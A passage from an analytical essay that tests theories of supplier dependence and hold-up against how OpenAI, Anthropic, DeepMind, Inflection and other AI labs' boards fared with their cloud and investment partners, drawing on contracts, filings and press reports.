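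OpenAI's deal with Amazon may be a better example of hold-up, but with Microsoft as the exposed party. Microsoft had put billions of dollars and years of scarce compute into OpenAI, and Nadella had worried about that exposure. The exclusivity terms apparently left unclear how they applied to agents that keep a memory. OpenAI used that gap to bring in Amazon, and within two months Microsoft had given up its exclusivity altogether.

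But Microsoft may have accepted the new terms because it wanted to leave the old arrangement, not because it was forced to. By then it could use other labs' models, and many customers wanted its data centers, so it may have had a strong bargaining position. It also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue and no longer had to worry about a sudden declaration of AGI.

### New suppliers brought better terms

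The fourth prediction is that once a lab has alternatives, it gets better terms and its board regains its powers. OpenAI's terms did improve as it added suppliers. It was limited to one cloud in 2019 but could use any cloud in 2026.

Showing that the suppliers caused the improvement is harder, because Microsoft often gave permission first. Microsoft allowed the Oracle deal as an exception, and it gave up exclusivity on new capacity before OpenAI signed with CoreWeave and Google. The Amazon deal is the strongest evidence for the prediction, because OpenAI signed it while Microsoft still had exclusive rights, and apparently over Microsoft's objections.

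Microsoft also had reasons to loosen the contract. Wes Miller, an analyst whom Foley quotes, thought the April amendment would help distract regulators worried about lock-in. His colleague David Berry pointed out that Microsoft can now pick the best models from several labs, while OpenAI has to be the best to attract cloud companies.

The prediction was less accurate about the board. This table, based mostly on Not For Private Gain's comparison, shows how the nonprofit's formal powers changed.

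| | 2019 to October 2025 | Since October 28, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control of the business | Over management generally | Over safety and security decisions |
| Directors of the business | The nonprofit's own board was in charge | The nonprofit appoints them all, but other shareholders can help remove them |
| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No special right |
| Duty to put the mission ahead of profit | On all matters | On safety and security matters |

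So OpenAI gained freedom from Microsoft while the nonprofit lost formal power over OpenAI. The nonprofit would have lost more under OpenAI's original proposal of December 2024, which left it with no control beyond a minority shareholder's rights. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before they agreed not to object. The nonprofit therefore kept most of its remaining power because public officials who could sue intervened, not because OpenAI had new cloud suppliers.

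One of those concessions could be more useful than the AGI clause was. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee doesn't have to decide whether the model is AGI, and with several suppliers OpenAI would suffer less if one objected to the halt. A fairer test of the prediction would be a disputed release that Microsoft or Amazon was waiting for.

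It is unclear how far the committee's power extends to Microsoft, which has its own license. For models built after AGI, the published terms require only "appropriate safety guardrails". In November 2026 Microsoft was close to selling about $500 million in additional cloud services to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, which wanted them mainly to use OpenAI's models. The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI* suggests that OpenAI couldn't simply forbid a sale it disliked.

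### Mutual dependence did not lead to a merger

The fifth prediction is that two companies that depend heavily on each other will make fewer threats and feel more pressure to merge. OpenAI and Microsoft clearly depended heavily on each other by the end of 2025. OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $281 billion, according to Foley. 陆 estimates that OpenAI supplied about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue in the year to June 2026. OpenAI warned investors that its business could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended the partnership, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a 'Risk Factor' Ahead of Potential IPO*. OpenAI called the warning a standard disclosure.

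OpenAI and Microsoft didn't merge, though. Each looked for other partners, which is one of Emerson's ways for a dependent party to improve its position. Microsoft's 27% stake gave it a financial interest in OpenAI's success, but the stake had been 32.5% before OpenAI's latest funding rounds, so the ownership tie was weakening. Merger regulation may partly explain why the companies stayed separate. Britain's CMA had spent more than a year examining the partnership, and a full merger would have faced a much harder review.

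The evidence on threats is mixed. Microsoft withheld its approval in 2025, and OpenAI reportedly considered legal action, so high mutual dependence didn't prevent conflict. But there is no report that Microsoft threatened to cut off OpenAI's compute, or that OpenAI threatened to stop paying. Each side seems to have preferred pressure that wouldn't end the relationship. Overall, the case counts against the prediction about mergers and weakly supports the one about threats.

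### Who gained OpenAI's new freedom

Much of the freedom went to OpenAI's managers, who can now choose among cloud companies without asking Microsoft. In theory, the nonprofit could direct that choice through the company directors it appoints. But in November 2025, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain warns that if these directors put the company first, the nonprofit's power over appointments would mainly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

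The nonprofit's finances may also make it less cautious. The warrant pays out only if OpenAI's share price grows by an average of almost 17% a year for 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could influence the safety committee when it decides whether to hold back a model.

New investors gained influence as well, because OpenAI needs so much of their money. When OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June, an analyst told Fortune (2026) that the company had few other sources for the capital it needed. In December, Ehsan (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Burning $45 Billion This Year, 80% More Than It Planned* that the listing had been delayed until 2027 and that OpenAI's latest funding round kept shrinking. OpenAI depends less on Microsoft for compute than it did, but it may depend more on investors.

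The conversion also let shareholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the nonprofit can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If votes follow the October 2025 stakes, the nonprofit has 26% and the other shareholders have 74%. Removing a director whom the nonprofit supported would then take about 90% of the other shareholders' votes. That would be impossible without Microsoft, because the rest have only 47% of the total.

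That protection will weaken as OpenAI sells new shares. If the nonprofit's stake fell to 15% and Microsoft's shrank in proportion, the remaining shareholders would have about 69% and could remove a director without either's votes. The nonprofit would still choose the replacement. Aguilar and Bracy explain that this right comes from a special class of stock, so the nonprofit would keep it even if it sold all its ordinary shares. But a director who wanted to stay would have a reason not to anger the other investors by delaying a profitable model.

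## Third test: Anthropic's several suppliers, non-voting shareholders and trust

Anthropic's arrangements are almost the opposite of OpenAI's in 2023. Anthropic buys compute from several companies, most of its partners' shares carry no votes, and a trust with no money at stake elects most of its directors. If reliance on a single supplier weakened OpenAI's board, Anthropic's board should be much stronger. Anthropic is also easier to study, because it had to publish its accounts and many of its contracts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

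### Who elects the directors

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, which mostly keep votes and money apart.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public and other ordinary investors, including the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
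| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The trust picks four of the seven directors, according to *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's German version of a Wall Street Journal article. The founders control the general vote, which fills the other three seats. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes two exceptions to the founders' control. If most of the founders can't agree, the votes from their share are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. The share disappears if fewer than three of the seven founders remain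 at the company for 90 days.

Partners with Class N shares can't vote out a director and have no direct route to control. A partner could sell its shares to an unrelated buyer, who would then get Class A votes, but those would still count toward the 49.9%. Even if the founders' share disappeared, the Class A holders would elect only three directors.

The trust has been weaker in practice than its majority suggests. One of its four directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the blogger loops (2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. If Amodei and the other two shareholder-elected directors had wanted to launch a model, the trust's directors couldn't have stopped them. No supplier was involved,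 and the trust could have regained its majority at any time by filling the seat.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders would vote their Class F share and the employees presumably their Class E shares. Anthropic filed its charter and the trust agreement with its prospectus, and one of them should state how large a majority of employees this takes. Anyone relying on the trust's independence needs to check the figure, because the override would be usable in an ordinary dispute if it took a bare majority, but only in a crisis if it took 85%.

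Even a high threshold might not protect the trust in a crisis. About 97% of OpenAI's employees signed the letter against their board in November 2023, and they and a founder won by threatening to leave. A similar coalition at Anthropic could win by voting.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, adds that employees lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a rival. This keeps the votes with people who have stayed, but it wouldn't discourage anyone from leaving, because the stock has no monetary value.

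One advantage of the override is that Amazon and Google have no part in the decision if only founders and employees can overrule the trust. An older worry was that the two companies might use their large holdings to help outvote the trustees.

### Partners that supply, invest, resell and compete

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's suppliers, investors, customers and competitors, and all three also resell Claude. When Anthropic announced a funding round in May 2026, it said Claude was available on all three companies' clouds and that Amazon was still its primary cloud provider and training partner.

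The second prediction, that a board is weakest when one firm supplies compute, capital and distribution, doesn't cover Anthropic's arrangement, in which three firms each supply some of all three. In the invented example used for that prediction, a lab that loses all three resources suffers a harm of 75. If each cloud company supplied a third of each resource, a quarrel with one of them would cause a harm of 25, and a board that could avoid a harm of 30 by acting would do so even if it was certain of retaliation.

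But a late model would leave all three with nothing new to sell, so they might all object to the same decision. If they all retaliated, the loss would be 75 again. That seems unlikely, because any supplier that held back could pick up the business the others gave up. Their interests are also mixed. For example, when Claude is late, Google loses some sales and perhaps some of the value of its stake, but its own models face less competition.

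The investment contracts could put more pressure on the board than the shares do. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan 2026) reports that Google committed up to $40 billion in April 2026, of which $30 billion depended on milestones. Rijo found that Google can tie that $30 billion to revenue targets, which reward haste, while Amazon's further funding depends on computing capacity. The targets are blacked out in the published contracts.

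The contracts also limit how much of Anthropic the partners can own. Nolan reports a 15% cap for Google, and Rijo reports a 12% cap for Amazon. In June, however, estimates based on Amazon's filings put its stake in the mid-to-high teens. Amazon's cap may exclude some of its holdings, such as notes it hasn't yet converted into shares.

The stock market listing made Anthropic much less dependent on its partners for capital. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had received $91.6 billion from selling Class A shares at $83 each in the public offering. It sold another $26.0 billion of Class N shares to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, the memory maker Micron and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. Together the sales raised $117.6 billion before fees, more than three quarters of it from the public offering. The total was nearly twice what Anthropic had said earlier in the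 month that it expected the public offering to raise. Amazon did not buy Class N shares.

Anthropic has also reduced its dependence on suppliers for compute, though by less. Forlini reports that Anthropic's software for spreading work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD took "years of significant investment to build". Being able to move its work should get Anthropic better terms from its present suppliers, but in a shortage other suppliers might have no capacity to spare.

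### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Press reports of Anthropic's commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars because they count different things:

- Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, give $417 billion for future compute and infrastructure leases.
- Forlini adds capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion, and gets $542 billion to $567 billion.
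- KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters story based on a confidential draft of the prospectus, covers six partners over a decade.
- Kahn combines cloud purchases with chip leases and arrives at as much as $750 billion.

The most complete figure comes from the amendment Anthropic filed on November 2. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company had signed about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, including contracts signed after September 30. Almost all of this was for compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that some of the payments run to 2045 and that $213.8 billion of the total is subject to conditions or termination rights. The remaining $681.6 billion, or about 76%, is not.

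The largest named contracts for cloud computing are these:

| Supplier | Amount | Term | How Anthropic can get out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google commits a material breach and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon commits a material breach and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | The same for Microsoft, or for any block of capacity it hasn't delivered |
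| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and AIStockWire are the sources for the three cloud companies' terms. AIStockWire checked the exit rights against the November 10 amendment. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. The extra Google capacity that Forlini counts is in addition to Google's minimum.

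None of the three cloud contracts lets Anthropic exit because its plans have changed. If the board decided that training a more capable model was too dangerous and wanted half as much compute, Anthropic would still owe the minimums. The long terms also protect Anthropic to the extent that they oblige the cloud companies to keep supplying it.

The four contracts in the table add up to $396.7 billion at most, less than half of the total. Much of the rest is for leases. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, outside companies find the land, power and buildings and run the data centers, and Anthropic leases the compute from them. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. Anthropic expects Direct to make up a growing share of its compute, and describes the plan as a way to depend less on its competitors. A landlord with no AI model of its own has less reason to favor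 a rival or to care when Claude's next version comes out, but the rent adds to Anthropic's fixed costs.

Anthropic can put off part of its chip rent under an agreement Rijo describes, in which Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in notes in place of quarterly lease payments. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period, and each quarter's interest is added to the debt. At 9%, $10 billion of notes would grow to about $15.6 billion in five years. The agreement gives Anthropic more cash today, but a future board will have larger debts to consider when it wants to delay something.

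### The supplier that could leave first

SpaceX may have been Anthropic's largest supplier by cost in the third quarter of 2026, though it is not a typical cloud partner. Rijo reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion that quarter on compute under short-term commitments. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that SpaceX received about $5.03 billion over the same three months from a customer it calls "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. The figures are so close that SpaceX probably supplied most of the short-term compute. If so, it accounted for about half of Anthropic's $9.9 billion bill for compute and infrastructure, but less than half of the capacity, because short-term compute costs more.

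Customer B also provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue. On size alone, each company depends heavily on the other, and SpaceX would lose a lot by leaving if it couldn't find another customer. But in June, SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because of the shortage, or could be used for its own AI models. SpaceX had a reason to play down its dependence, because it was arguing that it didn't have to publish the contracts. Still, if it believes what it said, it can credibly threaten to leave.

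Cape Fear Advisors also quotes Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, as saying that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. Under the June terms, either side could have given notice from about August. By October, the earliest date for giving notice had moved to January 2027, and the monthly price at full delivery had risen from $1.25 billion to about $3.1 billion. These changes gave Anthropic a few more months of security but left it more exposed after that.

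This complicates the second prediction. SpaceX supplies compute but doesn't resell Claude through a large cloud business or appear among the strategic investors, so the prediction implies that it is a much smaller threat to the board than Amazon. But SpaceX can give notice in January, while Amazon has a ten-year contract and a stake worth hundreds of billions of dollars to protect. For the first half of 2027, contract length probably matters more than how many things a supplier provides. There is no sign that SpaceX has asked Anthropic for anything except money.

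Short contracts also make compute more expensive, so a lab pays for the freedom to leave its suppliers. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed this mainly on the short-term compute, which costs "significantly more" than the same compute under longer contracts, and on a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations. If we assume the short-term compute cost 50% more, the same compute would have cost $3.3 billion under longer contracts, and Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.1 billion.

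### What a late release would cost

The sixth prediction is that fixed commitments can make a board give way to pressure for revenue even when no supplier threatens it. Anthropic came close to describing this when it told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, as Kahn reports. This wording is partly standard, since companies selling shares list everything that could go wrong, but the figures support it.

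Sean reports that $69.8 billion of the commitments fell due in the 12 months after September 30, an average of about $17.5 billion a quarter. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion. At that pace, its entire revenue would not quite cover those payments.

The revenue is also much less certain than the bills. About 80% of it in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, many of which can leave at short notice. At the end of June, customers had committed by contract to only about $10.8 billion of future spending. So far, though, customers have mostly stayed and spent more. Judging by the retention figure that Rijo quotes, a typical group of existing customers was spending about nine times as much by September as a year earlier.

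Suppose the board delays a model for three months, and customers who would have used it go to a rival, leaving revenue 20% below its third-quarter pace, a loss of $3.4 billion. If Anthropic paid only for the compute it used, and its compute costs fell in line with revenue, it would save about $2.0 billion, because those costs were 58 cents for every dollar of revenue. The delay would then cost $1.4 billion. If its payments were fixed, it would save nothing, and the delay would cost the full $3.4 billion. Researchers could use the idle chips, which would have some value but wouldn't bring in money to cover the payments.

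The loss could also last longer than the delay.

| | Customers return after three months | Customers stay away for two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue lost | $3.4 billion | $27.2 billion |
| Share of Anthropic's available money | About 1% | About 11% |
| Google funding that could depend on missed targets | Probably none | Up to $30 billion |

Anthropic has about $249.5 billion available, made up of the $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September and the $117.6 billion from its share sales. Losing the Google funding differs from losing the revenue, since Anthropic would have had to give Google something in return, probably shares. But Anthropic still wouldn't have that money when its bills came due.

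Suppose the board values the harm avoided by the delay at $10 billion. It would then accept a guaranteed loss of $3.4 billion. But if there is a probability *q* that customers stay away for two years, the expected loss in billions of dollars is 3.4 + 23.8*q*, which passes 10 when *q* is about 28%. A board that put the probability at one in three would release the model on time, even if Amazon and Google said nothing.

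But the example also shows that Anthropic can afford to wait for now. Its available money would cover three and a half years of payments at the current rate, even with no revenue. The payments will rise as new data centers open, and much of that money will go into them. So if the sixth prediction is right, the pressure should be weak in the months after the share sale and get stronger later, especially if growth slows, as Anthropic expects.

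Competition and fixed payment commitments would produce similar behavior. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down by itself and wants any slowdown to apply to the whole industry. A company with no fixed commitments could take the same view, because rivals would overtake it if it slowed down alone. To separate the two causes, an analyst would need to compare release decisions made when large payments were coming due with those made when they weren't, at times when rivals were about equally close. The prospectus can show how much pressure the directors face, but not whether they gave in to it.

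### When partners and Anthropic wanted different things

Anthropic's decision to sell Claude on several clouds is a fair test of Amazon's power. Amazon had invested about $8 billion since 2023 and presumably wanted Claude to stay off its largest competitor's cloud. Anthropic signed with Microsoft anyway in November 2025. Amazon didn't visibly retaliate. The following spring it invested another $5 billion, promised up to $20 billion more and signed the ten-year contract. Either Amazon had less power than its importance to Anthropic suggested, or it had too much to lose by using that power. However, more customers meant more revenue and more independence, so the trust had no reason to object. The case shows that Anthropic could defy a partner for commercial reasons, which is easier than doing so for safety.

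The Pentagon dispute of 2026 was a harder case, because Anthropic's position could cost its partners money. After a disagreement over the limits Anthropic placed on military use of Claude, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On August 27 a federal court ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the government, which gave them a reason to distance themselves from Anthropic.

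They don't appear to have done so. Anthropic said in late May, three months before the ruling, that Claude was available on all three clouds, and Amazon had signed its $110 billion contract in April. This is good evidence that the partners kept selling Claude to customers in general, but it doesn't show whether they kept offering it for military work, where the designation would have mattered most.

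This is roughly what we would expect if having multiple suppliers protects a lab. But the partners' interests were probably closer to Anthropic's than they look. They earned money from every other customer who used Claude, owned shares that would have fallen in value, and had little to gain from a precedent that let the government punish a technology supplier for its terms of use. The dispute would be stronger evidence if a partner had pressed Anthropic to give in and Anthropic had refused. It also tested management more than the trust, because the two may well have agreed.

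### A trust that works out of sight

The seventh prediction is that a board's powers can fade without visible conflict. Anthropic's trust is a natural place to look for this because it works mostly in private. Bilanz calls the trust opaque and reports that it can stop company decisions. But according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic says in its prospectus that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The trust's influence comes mainly from choosing directors and giving advice, so it would have to stop a decision through the directors it elected.

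The trust has some protection against being kept uninformed. Under the charter that applied before the share sale, Anthropic had to notify it in advance of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, according to loops. This notice would give the trust time to act if, for example, a partner wanted its own copy of a powerful model. Advance notice doesn't help with the less visible problem in the prediction, in which managers stop proposing anything the partners would dislike.

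The trustees seem well protected from suppliers. Anthropic (2026) said they are independent of its management and investors when it announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. Of the other three, one runs a health organization, one runs a national security think tank, and one teaches physics at Harvard. A fifth seat was empty in late October.

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. If he is right, the trust might rarely object to a launch because its members don't see that as their job or can't judge the technical evidence. That would look the same as a trust that had lost power under pressure from suppliers. The board vacancy is also hard to interpret. The trust gave up some of its power by leaving one of its four seats empty for months, but a slow search or a shortage of candidates without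 conflicts of interest is a likelier cause than supplier pressure.

The trust's own account of its work and the board's minutes would both help. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, ends with a commentary from the trust, which the trustees could use regularly to disagree in public. The minutes could show whether the trust's directors ever dropped an objection because of what Google or SpaceX might do.

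A better test may come soon. In the November 2 amendment, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" reach a threshold in its safety policy, which it defines as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". According to Rijo, reaching it could trigger extra safety rules. Following them might slow development of the models Anthropic needs to sell, just as SpaceX becomes free to give notice and the payments to Microsoft begin. Applying the rules in full and accepting the delay would count against the sixth prediction. If Anthropic instead raises the threshold or relaxes the rules, the directors' reasons will matter, because fear of falling behind a rival would lead to the same vote as fear of missing a payment.

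## Fourth test: labs that their partners absorbed or owned

OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed independent, but several other labs haven't. The two theories differ on which labs we should expect partners to take over. Resource dependence theory predicts takeovers of labs whose partners also need them badly, since Casciaro and Piskorski found more mergers where mutual dependence was high. Hold-up theory predicts takeovers of labs tied to a partner by investments that would be worth little with anyone else. Neither theory explains why a company would take over a lab it barely dealt with.

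### DeepMind inside Google

DeepMind, the London lab Demis Hassabis co-founded, sold itself to Google in 2014. *Book review*, a review of Mallaby's history of the lab, says Hassabis turned down a higher offer from Facebook. He wasn't enthusiastic about Google either, but he disliked raising money and resigned himself to giving up a good deal of control. As far as is publicly known, Google didn't rely on DeepMind's work before the sale, and DeepMind hadn't built its systems around Google's. DeepMind's need for capital explains why it sold, but neither theory predicts that the buyer would be Google.

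DeepMind was in its best bargaining position when it had two rich bidders, and an independent ethics board was reportedly a condition of the sale. According to a timeline by Andreas Kirsch, reproduced in the July 2026 commentary *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, the board met once, informally, in 2015 before Google and DeepMind effectively abandoned it. In Hart's theory of incomplete contracts, the owner decides whatever a contract leaves open, so a promise to create a board is worth little unless it also settles how often the board meets and what it can stop.

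DeepMind's leaders then spent years asking for a separate legal structure. Their proposals included a partial spinout and a legal form used by nonprofit groups, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). The founders thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build. Google ended the talks in April 2021. The Verge Today points to a commercial motive, since Google had been paying for DeepMind's large losses and wanted to make money from its research. This is plausible, but it is an outsider's reading. Singh adds that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

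By then DeepMind's leaders had almost nothing to bargain with except their own work, because Google owned the lab's models and code and supplied its computing power. Ownership had removed the usual hold-up problem, since Google had little to gain by overcharging its own subsidiary for chips, but it also gave Google the final say over how the lab was supervised. In April 2023, after ChatGPT's success, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group.

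Hassabis later said he had decided to redirect the energy going into "the trustless negotiation" to building real trust. He also said that safety "isn't about governance structures". He may have been right to give up a years-long negotiation he couldn't win. But he would have said the same things if he had changed his values to make Google's demands easier to accept, which Emerson calls cost reduction.

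A dispute over military work tested this trust. Google's 2018 AI principles ruled out weapons and surveillance. Google dropped those exclusions in 2025, and in 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, organized a petition asking Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to fight the deal, and more than 250 DeepMind employees signed it. Turner also proposed a review body and wrote to Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy staff. By Turner's account, they took no action on the proposal before Google signed the deal. Turner resigned. Hassabis maintained that DeepMind's principles hadn't changed, although he had co-written the post that removed the ban on weapons.

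In the same year, Anthropic kept its limits on military use in a dispute with the same customer, the Pentagon. As an independent lab, it could refuse and bear the consequences itself, while DeepMind's employees had to persuade a parent company. But it isn't clear that ownership explains the different outcomes. Hassabis may have agreed with the deal, and the commentary doesn't establish whether Google's chief executive overruled him. Anthropic's founders might have refused under any owner.

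The petition only asked an executive to object, so it put much less pressure on Google than OpenAI's staff put on their board in 2023 by threatening to resign.

DeepMind still describes its purpose in much the same terms as the independent labs do. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes all three companies as promising to benefit humanity. Anthropic's promise comes from its certificate of incorporation, and DeepMind's from the "About" page of its website.

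### Inflection's staff move to Microsoft

Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind founder, started Inflection in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman. They made it a public benefit corporation. *An Inflection point* (Suleyman, Hoffman and Simonyan, 2023) explained that this obliged them to balance shareholders' interests with those of people the company affected and with its stated purpose of improving human well-being. It called the legal form "a modest step in the right direction".

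Inflection raised more than $1.5 billion from backers including Microsoft, Nvidia and Bill Gates. Microsoft also gave it a line of credit. But Inflection built its main computing cluster with Nvidia and CoreWeave, so it doesn't seem to have depended on Microsoft for compute the way OpenAI did.

On March 19, 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman and Simonyan. Most of Inflection's 70 employees followed. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) lists the accompanying agreements, and Bloomberg's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff* supplies two prices that the regulator blacked out:

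- Microsoft got a non-exclusive license to Inflection's technology for $620 million.
- Inflection and its shareholders gave up any legal claims over the hiring for about $30 million.
- Microsoft enlarged Inflection's line of credit and loosened the limits on its use.
- Some of the departing employees would help Inflection during a transition period.

Fast Company Middle East's *Microsoft's Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion* cites an insider who said the full cost was higher than Microsoft's $650 million payment. According to a report by The Information that Siegler quotes, investors in the first large funding round, of $225 million, were to get back 1.5 times their money, and investors in the second, of $1.3 billion, were to get back 1.1 times theirs. If those multiples applied to everyone, the total would be about $1.77 billion (225 × 1.5 + 1,300 × 1.1, in millions). Microsoft's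 payment would cover little more than a third of that. Much of the rest could have come from money Inflection hadn't yet spent.

Inflection's board survived, and Hoffman stayed on it while also serving as a director of Microsoft, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). He therefore had duties to both sides of the deal. A new chief executive, Sean White, turned the company toward business customers. A year later, Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025) described the company as much less interested in pursuing superintelligence.

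Inflection apparently kept its public benefit status too. A March 2026 copy of its Wikipedia entry on Kris Yotam's wiki still lists the status, although that is weak evidence. But the legal duty applied to the company, and the people who built its models had left. The CMA found that they continued Inflection's work on consumer AI inside Microsoft, which isn't a public benefit corporation. None of the publicly reported terms extended the duty to their work there.

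The CMA found that Microsoft made its job offers only after Inflection and its shareholders had agreed to waive their claims, so in principle the board could have refused, or asked for a safety commitment in return. The case shows that a lab can keep a board and its legal form while losing its original mission and most of the people pursuing it. It doesn't show that a supplier can override a reluctant board, because the known terms are mostly about money and there is no sign that the directors wanted anything else.

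### Adept, Character.AI and later deals

Two similar deals followed within five months. In June 2024 Amazon hired David Luan, the chief executive of Adept, along with other founders and staff, and took a non-exclusive license to its technology. Adept was building AI agents that could operate ordinary software. Its best-known corporate backers were Microsoft and Nvidia, and there is little public evidence that it depended on Amazon before the deal. Adept said that continuing to build its own general models would have diverted too much of its attention from its product to fundraising. The remaining company focused on agents for businesses.

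In August 2024 Google rehired its former researchers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had founded the chatbot company Character.AI. Google also licensed the company's models, again without exclusivity, for a reported $2.7 billion that included buying out its investors. Character.AI had been a customer of Google's cloud. Most of its staff stayed, and it began relying more on other developers' models. Little is public about what happened on either company's board, and neither company was known to have a body like Anthropic's trust. These deals are therefore better evidence about takeovers than about governance.

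The best-known deals of 2025 involved companies that weren't frontier labs. In June Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. In July Google hired the leaders of Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, and licensed its technology for a reported $2.4 billion. These deals suggest that hiring a company's leaders had become a common way to get most of the benefits of a merger, whether or not the company trained large models.

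### Little sign of mutual dependence

To test the part of prediction 5 that concerns mergers, the table compares what each side had at stake before its deal.

| Lab and partner | What the lab relied on the partner for | What the partner mainly wanted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind and Google, 2014 | Nothing significant on record | Researchers |
| Inflection and Microsoft, 2024 | Some capital and credit | The team |
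| Adept and Amazon, 2024 | Little that is publicly known | The team and a license |
| Character.AI and Google, 2024 | Cloud computing | The founders and a license |

OpenAI and Microsoft depended on each other far more than any of these pairs did, and they didn't merge. Microsoft told the CMA that it had no interest in Inflection's chatbot or its users, because it already had Copilot, and that buying the whole company would have brought no material synergies. The prediction fits this evidence poorly, because the labs that lost their independence were mostly ones their partners could have done without.

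That verdict may be too strong, because merger law may be hiding some of the effect. A large company may avoid merging with a partner it really depends on because regulators would object, and it may hire a small lab's staff partly because that attracts less scrutiny. Hiring did not fully shield the Inflection deal, since the CMA decided that a team and its know-how could count as a business and reviewed the deal as a merger. It then cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor to matter.

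Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI may also have been behind the Inflection deal. By early 2024 Microsoft relied heavily on OpenAI for its best models, and four months earlier it had seen OpenAI nearly collapse. Hiring a team that could build models was a way to develop another source. *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection* reports that Nadella had been courting Suleyman for several months. The CMA blacked out most of Microsoft's reasons, so this motive is a guess. If it is right, an analyst who looked only at Microsoft and Inflection would have missed the dependence that helped bring about the deal.

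Hold-up theory is no better at predicting the buyer. There is little evidence that Inflection or Adept had built anything that only Microsoft or Amazon could use. The theory better explains what Microsoft bought. The CMA concluded that Inflection's employees were worth more together than if Microsoft had hired similar people one at a time, because they already had shared projects and ways of working. This shared experience was their most relationship-specific investment, and they took it with them to Microsoft.

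### Labs that were losing in the market

Weak sales are a simpler explanation for some of these deals. Pi, Inflection's chatbot, was free, and in February 2024 it ranked tenth of 14 chatbots by UK visits. Its share was under 5% and wasn't growing, while several rivals were gaining visitors. Microsoft argued that subscriptions were unlikely to pay for Inflection's future models. The CMA agreed that Inflection would have struggled to win customers. A company in that position might sell to almost any buyer, even one it hardly depended on.

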